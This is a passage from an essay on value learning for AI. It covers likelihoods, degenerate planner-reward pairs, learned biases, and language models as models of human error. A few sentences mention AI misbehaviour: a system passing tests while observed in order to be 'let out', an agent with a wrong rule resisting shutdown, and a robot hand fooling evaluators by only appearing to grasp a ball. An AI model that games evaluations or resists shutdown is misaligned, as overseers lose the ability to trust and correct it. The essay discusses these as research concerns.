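| Cocoa | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.175 | 0.7 |

The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly. Two designers could give their agents the same pool, prior and recordings of the same person, and the agents could still reach opposite conclusions if their likelihoods differed, because the data constrain the answer only through the likelihood.

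*Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) traces this result to a 1982 theorem in probability theory by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, which gives the condition under which a change of belief could have come from learning something. The condition is that, for some fixed number B, no hypothesis becomes more than B times as probable as it was. With a finite pool of hypotheses, this rules out only a change that gives some probability to a hypothesis that had none.

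Huttegger also proves a version that covers everything an agent might learn. It adds the requirement that the possible posteriors, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each piece of evidence is, average to the prior. Armstrong required the same of agents that might otherwise manipulate their own learning. In the example, c is the overall probability that the visitor says "tea". She says something else with probability 0.75, and the posteriors after those other remarks must average about 0.63 for tea, 0.27 for coffee and 0.1 for cocoa. So the perverse designer can't write a likelihood that makes the agent 70% sure of cocoa whatever it hears.

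In practice, this limit hardly restricts what an agent concludes from the evidence it gets. If each of a hundred remarks is "tea" or "coffee" with equal probability, there are 2^100 possible sequences, each with a probability of about 10^−30. Since c can be equally small, almost any posterior is possible after one particular sequence, and tiny adjustments to the posteriors after other sequences restore the average.

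The theorem proves that the conclusion depends on the likelihood, but it doesn't follow that the likelihood is as hard to write as the utility function. First, the theorem applies to hypotheses of every kind, including hypotheses about the weather. A thermometer reading of 30 degrees bears on the temperature only through an assumption about how thermometers respond to heat, and an agent with a strange enough assumption would conclude that it was freezing. That doesn't show that making a thermometer is as hard as finding out the temperature everywhere without one. Second, the formula for L contains Q, so a designer could use it to reach the right answer only if she already knew that answer. An honest designer writes one general rule before the evidence comes in, and how hard that is depends on what people are like.

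### Russell's square root

Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and worked on the original assistance games, objected to Alexander's metaphor of kicking the can, and Alexander printed the exchange. In Russell's example, someone asks you to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number in your head, and you instead write down an algorithm for square roots and prove it correct. Russell asks whether you have "just" kicked the can up a meta-level. If so, he says, all of computer science consists of kicking cans, and the field has never made any progress.

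The comparison holds for length, since the square root of a trillion-digit number has about half a trillion digits. But a method for finding it fits on one line. It starts with a guess x for the square root of N and repeatedly replaces x with the average of x and N/x. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.414216 for the square root of 2. The same method works for the trillion-digit number, and the person who writes it down doesn't need to know any digits of the answer.

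Replying in the same exchange, Yudkowsky agrees that learning preferences by a rule is progress compared with hard-coding them. He also thinks a rule that correctly learned all human preferences would almost certainly be much simpler than the preferences themselves, meaning that a shorter program could express it. But he denies that anyone knows such a rule, or that the right one must be simple enough to write in twenty lines of code. He expects any rule stated in English to be either too vague to mean anything or fatal, and he offers to show how. His main point in the exchange, that an agent with a wrong rule won't let people shut it down, belongs to a separate dispute.

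The thesis that human values are complex, which people often cite against value learning, includes the same concession. *Complexity of value*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, defines the thesis as the claim that there is no simple and "non-meta" solution. This leaves open a short program that learns what people want by studying them, even though no short program could state what they want. Both sides therefore accept that the rule may be far shorter than the values, so their disagreement can't be about length.

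### Short rules and long records

*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) makes this precise by defining the complexity K(x) of an object x as the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A string that repeats "01" thirty-two times is simple, because a short program can print it. For most strings, the shortest program isn't much shorter than the string itself. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most an amount that doesn't depend on x.

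Let U* be the candidate that comes out on top once a value learner has processed its evidence. Then

K(U*) ≤ K(likelihood) + K(prior) + K(data) + a constant.

To see why, take the shortest programs for the likelihood, the prior and the data, and join them to a program that applies Bayes' rule and prints the most probable candidate. The result is a program for U*, and the shortest program for U* can't be longer than this one. The constant is the length of the part that applies Bayes' rule. (The argument assumes that a program can find the winner, which it can if the pool is finite and the likelihoods are computable.)

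If a thousand guests each want either tea or coffee, a candidate utility function is a list of who wants what. There are 2^1000 such lists, and a typical one takes about a thousand bits to write. The designer gives every list the same prior and writes a likelihood in which each guest names the drink she wants with probability 0.9 each time she speaks. After the agent hears five remarks from each guest, the most probable list gives each guest the drink she named most often. If the designer is right about the guests, about nine of the thousand will get the wrong drink. The designer could use the same short rule for a million guests without knowing what any of them wants, because the guests supply that information.

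This is a real saving, and it shows that the likelihood need not already encode the values. But the bound limits only the length of a description of U*, and U* is whatever utility function the agent ends up with, whether or not it is the right one. The bound would hold equally if the agent learned from a billion bits of radio static instead of a billion bits of conversation. The rule that each guest names the drink she *doesn't* want with probability 0.9 is about as short as the original rule, but an agent that followed it with these guests would get about 991 orders wrong.

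The size of the saving also depends on how people err. In the example, every guest errs at the same rate and for no particular reason, so one number describes all the errors. Suppose instead that some guests ask for tea because the host is visibly making tea, some because their doctor is in the room, and some because they gave up coffee last year and are proud of it. Each pattern makes the likelihood longer. If human error has a few general causes, the likelihood can still be very short compared with human values. If error is as varied as the values themselves, the designer saves little. We can't tell from the bound which is the case, and neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky offers a measurement. Christiano expects error to be complicated, because evolution built human decision-making out of many interacting processes. Yudkowsky, who is no less pessimistic overall, expects the correct rule to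 be much simpler than the values.

Small mistakes may also matter more with values than with drinks. Nine wrong orders spoil the party for only nine people, but Arbital argues that human values are fragile, so an agent with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of a worthwhile life might achieve none of the value rather than 95% of it. The missing bytes might be the ones requiring that somebody be conscious to live the life. If so, the data must be relevant to every part of the definition as well as plentiful, and the likelihood must let the agent recognize that relevance.

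Language models make the bound easier to satisfy than it was when Yudkowsky wrote. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing contains a lot of information about what people value, which nobody has to write by hand, and a designer could treat the model's answers to moral questions as part of the data. The designer still needs a rule for how those answers relate to the true utility function, because the people who wrote the training text made mistakes, flattered each other and argued for things they later regretted.

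### Scorpions and flu vaccines

How much data a value learner needs depends on how far a person's values follow from one another. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) starts from the fact that people never get to show what they think of most possible outcomes. He would hate to have a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but he has never had occasion to run away from one. An agent that learns only from behaviour has to infer such values from the ones people do show, which he calls the value generalization problem. It couldn't do this if human values were unrelated to one another.

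His answer is that the items are related. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, and yet he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everybody values, such as health. People value many outcomes for what those outcomes lead to. He expresses this with the formula

V(o) = r(o) + Σ_i Impact(o, x_i).

V(o) is the total value a person gives to an outcome o, and r(o) is the part of that value she gives it for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much she thinks o changes what she can expect from a further outcome x.

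Suppose Miriam is considering a flu vaccination. Having the flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. The vaccine's impact is then −5 − (−20) = 15. If a sore arm is worth −2 to her, being vaccinated is worth 13. An agent that knows these things can predict that she will get the vaccine, even if it has never seen her make such a choice. If the agent instead knows only her beliefs and the value she places on a sore arm, and sees her get vaccinated, it can infer that avoiding the flu is worth at least 2/0.15, or about 13, to her.

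De Font-Reaulx argues that the usual methods miss this because they represent her values by a single utility function, which can show that she likes being vaccinated but not why. An agent that thought the vaccination was good in itself might keep offering it after the flu had died out. This is a strong objection to simple likelihoods. If he is right about the structure, a limited record of behaviour can reveal far more than the choices it contains.

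But the extra inferences depend on extra assumptions in the likelihood. If Miriam believes that the vaccine cuts her risk only from 20% to 19%, the same visit to the clinic implies that avoiding the flu is worth at least 200 to her. An agent that is wrong about her beliefs can be wrong about her values by a factor of fifteen. A person's beliefs are facts that an agent can investigate, but the designer still has to specify how the agent separates them from the person's values when both affect the same behaviour.

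It is also unclear how many values the structure covers. Arbital cites a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. In everyday life some of these look like means to others, since a little more freedom often makes people a little happier. Arbital objects that this connection no longer holds when an agent is powerful enough to find better means. An agent that cared only about happiness might produce many brains set to maximum happiness, and no freedom. So de Font-Reaulx's formula may fill in the scorpions and the vaccines correctly and still leave a long list of values in r(o) that the agent has to learn one by one.

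He himself raises another problem, in which someone smokes only because she falsely believes that it barely affects her health. An agent that understands the structure of her values perfectly still has to be told whether to bring her cigarettes.

### What could check a likelihood

Anyone can check the answer from Russell's algorithm by squaring it, without knowing how the algorithm works or what the root is supposed to be. This advantage does not depend on the algorithm's length. A similar check would help a designer looking for a likelihood, because a search can find a short program if there is a way to recognize success. Hutter describes a method, due to Leonid Levin, that runs all programs at once and gives a program of length ℓ a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time. It is far too slow to use as it stands, but in principle it finds any short solution if it can quickly verify each output.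 Without a way to verify them, it would produce many utility functions and no reason to prefer one. Yudkowsky similarly objects to searching for a rule automatically, because fallible people would have to provide the signal that marks a rule as correct.

Squaring the output of a square-root algorithm checks it because x² = N already defines the square root. The specification problem is to find such a definition for human values. Nobody has one, and anybody who did could give it to the agent directly. Russell's comparison therefore shows that a short procedure can produce a long answer, but nobody can yet prove a likelihood correct in the way he describes for the algorithm.

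One partial substitute is to see how well the likelihood predicts what people do. In the original drinks example, though, the plain-speaking rule and the polite rule both give a probability of exactly one half that the visitor says "tea", so no record of her remarks could favour either rule. As *Future directions for ambitious value learning* summarises, nobody can infer both a person's mistakes and her utility function from her behaviour without additional assumptions.

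A designer could instead compare what the agent has learned with what the person values. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) develops efficient tests for doing this with robots. The tester supplies a reward function, and an algorithm condenses it into a short test that any robot can take. If the tester can't write down her reward function, the algorithm can infer it from her answers to questions, but this inference needs its own likelihood. The tests are useful for checking whether a particular robot shares values that the tester already has in some reliable form, but they can't produce that form in the first place.

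Marklund and colleagues assume that a person could write out her own preferences given enough time. If so, a likelihood is correct when it leads to the specification she would eventually have written. That gives the designer a clear standard, but applying it in full would require writing out the whole specification, which the value learner was supposed to make unnecessary.

In practice, researchers tend to compare one kind of evidence with another. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most of them never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. A system that agrees with people's stated preferences then passes the researchers' test, even if those preferences are mistaken.

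People can also look at what the agent proposes to do and object. This is a useful check, and it doesn't require a theory of value. Anyone who saw the agent bring coffee to a visitor who plainly wanted tea would reject the polite rule at once. Alexander needed only a few sentences to make the brain's reward circuits look like a bad guide to what he wants. Mathematicians also checked whether some definitions gave sensible answers in familiar cases before settling on them.

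However, this check can expose a bad likelihood only in cases that people examine and understand, and a good result in those cases is only weak evidence about the others. Soares retells a story about a program that learned to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did very well on the photographs its makers had set aside for testing, but failed on new ones. The pictures with tanks came from a cloudy day and those without from a sunny day, so the program had learned to recognize the weather. Soares concludes that designers who overlook some aspect of value when they train a system will probably also overlook it when they test the system. He adds that a system that knows it is being observed may pass every test in order to be let out.

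A discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?* gives an example of such checking applied to a serious proposal. A commenter suggested that the agent learn in two stages. It would first find out how people want their lives to go while they are still working out what they value. It would then learn the utility function only from lives like that, with safety, time to think and good company. Shah answered that this amounts to a model in which people can be mistaken about anything except how they want their lives to go. The commenter agreed that the model was wrong, since he was almost certainly mistaken about that too. For instance, he wanted protection from manipulation only because he didn't know how to let an AI argue with him safely. Shah thought the result might still be close enough for a great future, but neither of them could say how to find out.

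### One task and everything people care about

Checking is much easier when the agent has only one task. Shah calls value learning "ambitious" when the agent tries to infer everything people care about, well enough that maximizing the result would serve them better than their own efforts. Narrow value learning aims only at good behaviour in a limited domain. Christiano thinks the narrow version is often solvable, because people can be nearly rational in a limited domain and a simple model of their errors can be nearly right. He expects it to work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies.

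Alexander mentions a real case in which researchers had a pilot fly a helicopter and used the flights to set a few unknown numbers in a model. A program then flew the helicopter. The likelihood could be crude because the pilot was an expert, there were few numbers to find, and anyone could see whether the helicopter stayed in the air.

*AssistanceZero*, which studies assistance games with a vast number of possible goals, provides a more systematic test. It trained assistants for a building task with eight different human models, then paired each assistant with all eight. Because the researchers knew which structure the simulated human was trying to build, they could measure how much of it the pair completed and how many actions the human had to take. Assistants trained with rational or Boltzmann-rational models did worst. Those trained with piKL models, which combine planning with imitation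 of recorded human play, did best. A poor likelihood therefore reduced performance even in this narrow task, but the researchers could detect the problem and choose a better likelihood.

This kind of check works because the experimenters know the goal in advance. They can also give the same person different goals, such as building a tower and then a bridge, and compare what she does. This comparison matters because, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac stress, the likelihood depends on the human's entire policy, which includes what she would do if she had different goals. A designer can't make the same comparison for a value like caring about her children, because she can't stop caring about them on request.

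A task can have a goal that is short to describe without being narrow in this sense. Yudkowsky's example of a limited task is to develop molecular nanotechnology, use it to make a single strawberry, and then stop, with as few side effects as possible. He sees no strong reason why a rule for identifying such a task would have to be complicated, but he thinks nobody has found one. An agent with molecular nanotechnology could affect almost anything, so the condition on side effects has to cover almost everything people care about. De Font-Reaulx makes the complementary point that a program choosing the next song in a playlist needs to represent a person's values only for songs, because it can't affect anything else.

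A likelihood for a narrow task may therefore be far easier to write than one for human values as a whole, and a designer can often tell when she has got it wrong. A natural next step would be to observe people in tasks where the experimenter knows their goals, learn how their behaviour depends on those goals, and use the resulting model where nobody knows the goals. The designer would no longer write the likelihood herself, but she would be assuming that people make the same kinds of mistakes when choosing a career as when stacking blocks.

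## Learning the likelihood from data

Programs that recognize faces or translate French learn from many examples, and they find better rules than developers could write. Perhaps a value learner could learn its likelihood the same way. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) call this a natural suggestion in the era of deep learning, and they set out to test it in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*.

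Their example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. People often underestimate how long their work will take. A designer who doesn't know this will build some other explanation into the agent. If she assumes that people overvalue immediate pleasures, the agent may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete his draft so that he can enjoy writing it again. No designer can list every such habit in advance, but she wouldn't need to if the agent could learn from data how people act given what they want.

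### What behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent can't learn this from behaviour alone. They describe a person by two functions. The reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, and it plays the part of her utility function. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, which fixes what she does in every situation. The planner therefore contains all her skill, ignorance and bad habits. If her policy is π, then

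p(R) = π.

A human's behaviour shows only her policy, π. Like Christiano with his lookup table, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent already knows the whole policy, so it would learn nothing more by watching her. The agent has to infer a planner p and a reward function R from π, and every pair with p(R) = π fits perfectly.

To find the probability of her behaviour under a given reward function, the agent has to add up over all the planners she might have:

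P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) · P(p).

The first factor is 1 if p turns R into π, and 0 otherwise. The second, P(p), is the probability of planner p before any evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the likelihood is undefined without P(p).

Their first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. The proof takes one line, because a planner that returns π for every reward function satisfies the claim. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

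One natural explanation for why the woman sets her alarm for six but snoozes until seven is that she is weak-willed in the morning. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairs, which they call degenerate, that fit any policy. For this woman, they are as follows.

| Planner | Reward function | What the agent would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward function and always returns her actual policy | 0 for everything | She doesn't care what happens |
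| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for setting the alarm and for snoozing, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for setting the alarm and for snoozing, 0 for anything else | She always does the worst thing she can |

An agent that settled on the first pair would have no reason to help her. With the second it would protect her snoozing, and with the third it would try to stop her doing anything she now does. All three pairs and the natural reading predict her behaviour with probability 1. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies all four prior probabilities by the same number, so the odds between them never change.

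Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. If a person is perfectly rational, an agent can settle most of what is unclear about her reward function by watching her in enough different environments. More observation doesn't help here, because the degenerate pairs already fit her policy in every situation. The possible loss is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem from Everitt and others about corrupted rewards, which implies that whatever the agent does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. If the agent has two drinks and no idea which one the visitor wants, tossing a coin gives exactly half the worst loss on average.

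### A preference for simplicity

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation of their data, and Hutter makes that preference exact by giving a program of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference doesn't remove the degenerate pairs, even though they look more contrived than the natural reading.

A program for any pair that fits becomes a program for π when we add an instruction to apply p to R, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. A program for π also becomes a degenerate pair with only another line or two. The first pair adds "return π" and a zero, and the greedy pair adds "give 1 to whatever π does" and a search for the largest number. In any programming language that can express these steps briefly, the degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant of the length of the shortest pair that fits.

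Counting running time as well as length makes little difference. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the three pairs in the table, but a mixture that uses the first pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest could still meet the requirement.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any reading people would accept is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. They point out that an accurate account of a person has to quantify her biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

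This is weak support for the conjecture. It shows that the natural reading is long, but a degenerate pair is long too, because it contains the whole policy, including the chocolate and wine. If human behaviour comes from goals that people pursue with various biases, the shortest program for the behaviour may well compute it from those goals and biases. Physicists could similarly fit every observation ever made by listing them all, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws of nature.

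Another of their results does not need the conjecture. If the planner in the correct pair is changed to pursue the opposite of the reward function it receives, and every number in that function changes sign, the two changes cancel and the behaviour is identical. The length hardly changes either, since a programmer would only have to replace "max" with "min" and flip the numbers. Simplicity might therefore lead an agent to exactly the right goals and biases and still leave it unable to choose between those goals and their opposites. A difference of a few bits would decide between them, because ten bits change the odds by a factor of about a thousand, but which version is shorter depends on the programming language, not on the woman.

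### Normative assumptions

The agent therefore needs normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about the reward function or the planner that nobody can deduce from observed behaviour. One such assumption, that people mostly do what is roughly good for them, excludes the anti-greedy pair.

The theorem applies to human observers too, yet people constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions. They hope that a small set of these would be enough and that the rest could be learned from data.

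Observing what goes on inside a person's head might reveal some of what her behaviour doesn't. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if he has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out that he is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he holds them. Both reward functions explain the call, even though they are exact opposites.

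Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice, one that estimates her chances from the cards and one that estimates them from Bob's behaviour. A reader can tell which Alice is after the money by relying on the names of the variables, but activity in a brain has no such names. Somebody would still have to say which activity in Alice's brain represents the odds and which represents Bob's confidence, and justify that choice.

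Shah and colleagues show how much difference one assumption can make. They programmed artificial demonstrators to move around small grid worlds, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Some demonstrators planned perfectly, while others looked only a few steps ahead, gave in to small rewards along the way, or misjudged the risk of slipping. A neural network then had to learn from their behavior both how they planned and what the rewards were.

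When the network learned both the planner and the rewards from scratch, it predicted moves better than any other method in the study, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless as a guide to what the demonstrators wanted. With the perfect planner, for example, it predicted 72% of moves in new worlds, while no other method predicted more than 64%. But an agent pursuing the inferred rewards would have earned less than 3% of the reward available. Shah and colleagues then assumed that demonstrators are close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and only afterwards let it adjust the planner and the rewards together. Its predictions got worse, but the average reward rose to 86%.

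A designer who chose between these two networks by their predictions would pick the wrong one. Encouragingly, the assumption that fixed the second network can be stated in one sentence, but the network could not have learned it from any amount of data on the demonstrators' moves.

### Tasks with known rewards

A researcher can also give the agent cases in which the goal is already known. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues supplied the rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 demonstrations. The network learned from these how a demonstrator turns rewards into moves, then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. An agent that pursued the inferred rewards earned 89.5% of the maximum on average, compared with 79.7% when the network assumed Boltzmann choice and 67% when it assumed perfect planning.

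Despite those gains, the network introduced errors because it was only an approximate planner. For a perfect demonstrator, an exact calculation with the right assumption recovered 98% of the reward, while the network that learned from known rewards recovered 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the bias helps, but that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit at the time.

The researchers knew the rewards in this experiment because they had generated them at random and programmed the demonstrators to pursue them. This takes almost no effort, but none of the demonstrators are human.

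*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) tried a similar method on people. It assumed that a person chooses nearly as well as her beliefs allow, but that she may be wrong about what her actions will do. Twelve participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, and each place gave a task with a known goal. An algorithm then searched for the laws of motion under which the players' clumsy flying would have been close to the best possible. It found that they flew as if the game ran more slowly than it did.

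A second program used these laws to work out where players expected their controls to take the craft, then steered it there. Players crashed less and landed successfully more often. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

The method needs several tasks with known goals. With only one landing site, the algorithm could explain anything a player did by assuming she believed every button led straight to the flags. That explanation doesn't work for nine different sites, because she can't believe every button leads straight to all of them. In a simulated comparison, a method that tried to learn a person's beliefs and rewards together did much worse than one that first learned her beliefs from tasks with known rewards.

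Here the rewards were known because the experimenters told the players what to do. Stating the task takes only a sentence, but treating it as the players' reward assumes that they wanted to do as they were told. If a player crashed on purpose because she enjoyed it, the algorithm would attribute her crashes to mistaken beliefs about gravity. Reddy and colleagues note that they couldn't check the inferred beliefs against the players' real ones, which nobody knows, so they relied on the fact that the assistance worked.

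An agent that could learn beliefs in this way could tell that it shouldn't bring cigarettes to someone who smokes only because she wrongly thinks smoking is harmless. But in the continuous tasks, the algorithm fit at most seven numbers, all describing the physics of a simple game. Modeling a person's beliefs about her health would require many more.

### Skipping the planner

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. The training data consist of many tasks, each with recorded behaviour and a set of situations labelled with their true reward. One part of the network condenses the behaviour into a summary of the task, and another part uses this summary to predict the reward in a given situation. Training reduces the squared difference between the predictions and the labels.

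Suppose the records show a thousand past visitors who said "tea", and nine hundred of them wanted tea. If tea is worth 1 to those who want it and 0 to the rest, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.9. The agent in the drinks example got the same number from Bayes' rule and a handwritten likelihood. If the records came from visitors who politely ask for the opposite of what they want, the network would learn 0.2 just as easily, and nobody would have to write a likelihood that accounts for their politeness.

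The paper's main theorem generalizes this. As the data grow, the network's prediction approaches the average of all the reward functions that could have produced the behaviour, weighted by their probability. Dewey's value learner computes the same kind of average in its inner sum, Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h). Since total reward is a sum, the policy that does best on the average reward function also does best on average across the possible reward functions, and no method can do better in expectation from the same behaviour.

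The theorem assumes that the network can represent the right answer, that training finds it, and that the labelled situations cover everything the agent may encounter. It also assumes that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training data. That distribution includes how common each goal is (the prior) and how people with each goal behave (the likelihood). So whoever assembles the data supplies both without writing either down.

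The experiments used a simulated robot arm. In one, the system had to learn from gestures, in which the arm reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked anything up. Robots that trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 means the object is at the goal and 0 means it is no closer than at the start. Robots that trained on the true rewards scored 0.90, and those that imitated the gestures scored 0 or less. The system also coped with an arm that consistently reached for the wrong place, as long as the wrong place depended on the goal in a regular way. On the grid worlds from 2019, Schwarzer and colleagues matched or beat the earlier method with every kind of demonstrator.

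These results required a lot of labels. The standard training set had 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled situations each, or 12.8 million labels. The system scored 0.50 at reaching a point and 0.02 at picking up and placing an object when it was trained on 80 tasks with 100 situations each and the demonstrations circled the wrong position. It also failed when the robot got into situations that the labels didn't cover, where it sometimes mistakenly predicted a high reward and the robot pursued it.

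A simulator supplied every label, and programmed routines rather than people moved the arm. Schwarzer and colleagues leave it to future work to estimate rewards from people's comparisons, occasional annotations or facial expressions. These are all evidence about what a person wants, so learning from any of them would require a likelihood.

When an experimenter can assign the goal, specifying known rewards takes much less work. "Land between the flags" is a short instruction, and what the agent learns from it carries over to flights whose destination it hasn't been told. How far it carries over depends on whether people make the same mistakes in different tasks. Shah and colleagues assume they do, and call this a strong assumption, since people probably have special habits for particular kinds of task.

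For human values as a whole, the corresponding labels would have to record how good a person's life is, by her own standards, in each of many situations. An experimenter can't assign a person her values, and anyone who could identify them reliably would already be doing the value learner's job. The method would still save work if a few thousand labels were enough for millions of other cases, but those labels would be a new specification of values in the form of examples.

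### Language models as human models

Language models have already learned from more records of human life than any experimenter could collect. Matthew Barnett (2023) argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that they go a long way towards solving the specification problem, which he takes to be writing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. GPT-4, he writes, gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally does what people intend rather than what they literally say. On his account, a designer could soon describe any outcome to a model, ask whether it was good, and use its answer as the function's output.

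Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, which is the issue Yudkowsky focuses on in his reply under the post. Yudkowsky says he never doubted that a superintelligence could predict what people would approve of, and that the hard part is giving an AI preferences rather than predictions. This is a serious objection to optimism about AI in general, but not to Barnett's point about specification. Dewey's agent maximizes whatever function its designers give it, so for such an agent the whole problem is finding the function.

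A more direct reply is that a program that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers what is good would be just as short, and nobody thinks it would solve much. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger on the telephone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, whereas a language model can take in all the relevant detail. That is a real advantage, but the comparison still shows that the program's shortness matters little, because the result depends on who answers. Barnett asks only for the judgment of an average person, and an average person could not say whether the woman with the alarm really wants to get up at six.

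A designer could also use a language model as the human model, and ask it how people with given values would behave. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests something similar for people who evaluate an AI's work. In an early experiment, evaluators approved of a robot hand that seemed on video to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. An agent that knew the evaluators believed the hand was grasping the ball could infer that they liked the grasping.

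Lang and Forré work out how much an agent could learn in this way if it knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly. Suppose she believes that every tidy room is also clean, and gives tidy rooms a score of 10. She may value tidiness at 10 and cleanliness at 0, the reverse, or any split in between. A robot that can tidy a room without cleaning it needs to know the split. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator sees enough cases in which her beliefs about tidiness and cleanliness differ. Since nobody has a list of the concepts people judge by, Lang and Forré propose taking them from the internal workings of a large pretrained model. They prove that this can work even if the model's concepts differ from the evaluator's, provided that a linear map translates one set into the other and respects her beliefs. They have not yet tested the proposal on real evaluators.

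The evidence on whether language models know how people err is mixed. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, compared GPT-4o and other models of its time with a large set of human decisions. The models assumed too much rationality, both when they simulated people and when they predicted people's choices. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models match how people expect others to act rather than how they do act. A value learner that relied on such a model of people would tend to mistake errors for preferences, and might decide that the graduate student had wanted to miss his deadline.

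Newer models aren't necessarily better in this respect. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested many language models with experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people on questions of preference, but on questions of belief they often gave the rational answer, which people often don't. This is a reason not to treat a capable model's own answers as a sample of human ones, though a model that avoids a mistake may still be able to predict that people will make it.

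Training a model on human decisions should help it predict them. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* argues for replacing theories that each cover one kind of task with a single model of the human mind. But even a perfect model of this kind would give the agent only the policy π, which Armstrong and Mindermann assumed the agent had from the start.

Language models contain something more useful than predictions, because people write about their mistakes. They complain that they overslept again, advise friends to leave bad jobs, and apologize for what they said when drunk. A designer can use a model trained on such writing to learn which acts people regard as mistakes. The designer then only needs to assume that what people call a mistake usually is one. This assumption is still normative, but it is short, and it excludes all three degenerate pairs, because under each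 of them either all of a person's acts are mistakes or none are.

People disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can affect how people describe their own values. So the designer must also decide whose judgments count, and under what conditions.

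### Where the regress can stop

Each of these methods moves the designer's choice up a level. Instead of writing the likelihood, she chooses the data the agent learns it from, or a rule for deciding which human judgments to trust. Yudkowsky calls a rule that finds people's values a meta-rule, and a program that learns a meta-rule would need a meta-meta-rule. In 2017, the only proposal he knew of for one was to set up a signal for correct answers and search for a program that receives that signal.

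Besides doubting the people who would give the signal, he objects that nobody could trust the learned rule. Unless the rule is very compact and readable, good behaviour during development gives little assurance about behaviour afterwards. The network that Schwarzer and colleagues trained is not readable, and it went wrong in cases its labels didn't cover. They could see this because the simulator gave them the true reward for comparison, which somebody using the same method on real people would not have.

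A regress like this always ends, because the designer eventually writes something down. That does no harm if what she writes is true and any small errors in it cause only small errors in what the agent learns. Suppose that visitors name the drink they want nine times out of ten, and that whoever labels the training data gets one label in twenty wrong at random. The agent then learns a probability of 0.86 instead of 0.9 and still brings the right drink. But if the labeller assumes that everyone wants what they ask for, the labels match the requests every time. The agent then learns a probability of 1, and however many labels it gets, it will never discover that some visitors are only being polite.

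People faced a similar regress with thermometers, because they could check one against another only if they already trusted the second. They solved this by marking the scale from things whose temperature they could rely on without a thermometer, such as melting ice and boiling water. Tasks with assigned goals can serve as similar reference points for a human model, as can cases in which nobody doubts what a person wants, such as not having a scorpion in the bedroom. A designer who starts from many such cases has a sound basis for judging similar ones.

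Unlike them, the woman with the alarm clock has no assigned goal, and people who know her well might disagree about what she wants. A human model fitted to scorpions and spacecraft will still produce an answer about her, but its designer has nothing to compare the answer with, unless, as Armstrong suggests, the procedure for finding out her values partly determines them.

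## The true utility function as a fact that evidence reveals

Anyone who complains that a likelihood led an agent to the wrong utility function seems to assume that there is a right one. On the most natural view, the woman with the alarm clock either wants to get up at six or she doesn't, regardless of what anyone concludes from her snoozing. The true utility function is then a fact about the world, like the height of a mountain, and her behaviour is evidence about it. This would help designers, because a capable agent has to be good at learning facts anyway, but they would still have to tell it which fact to look for.

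### The sealed envelope

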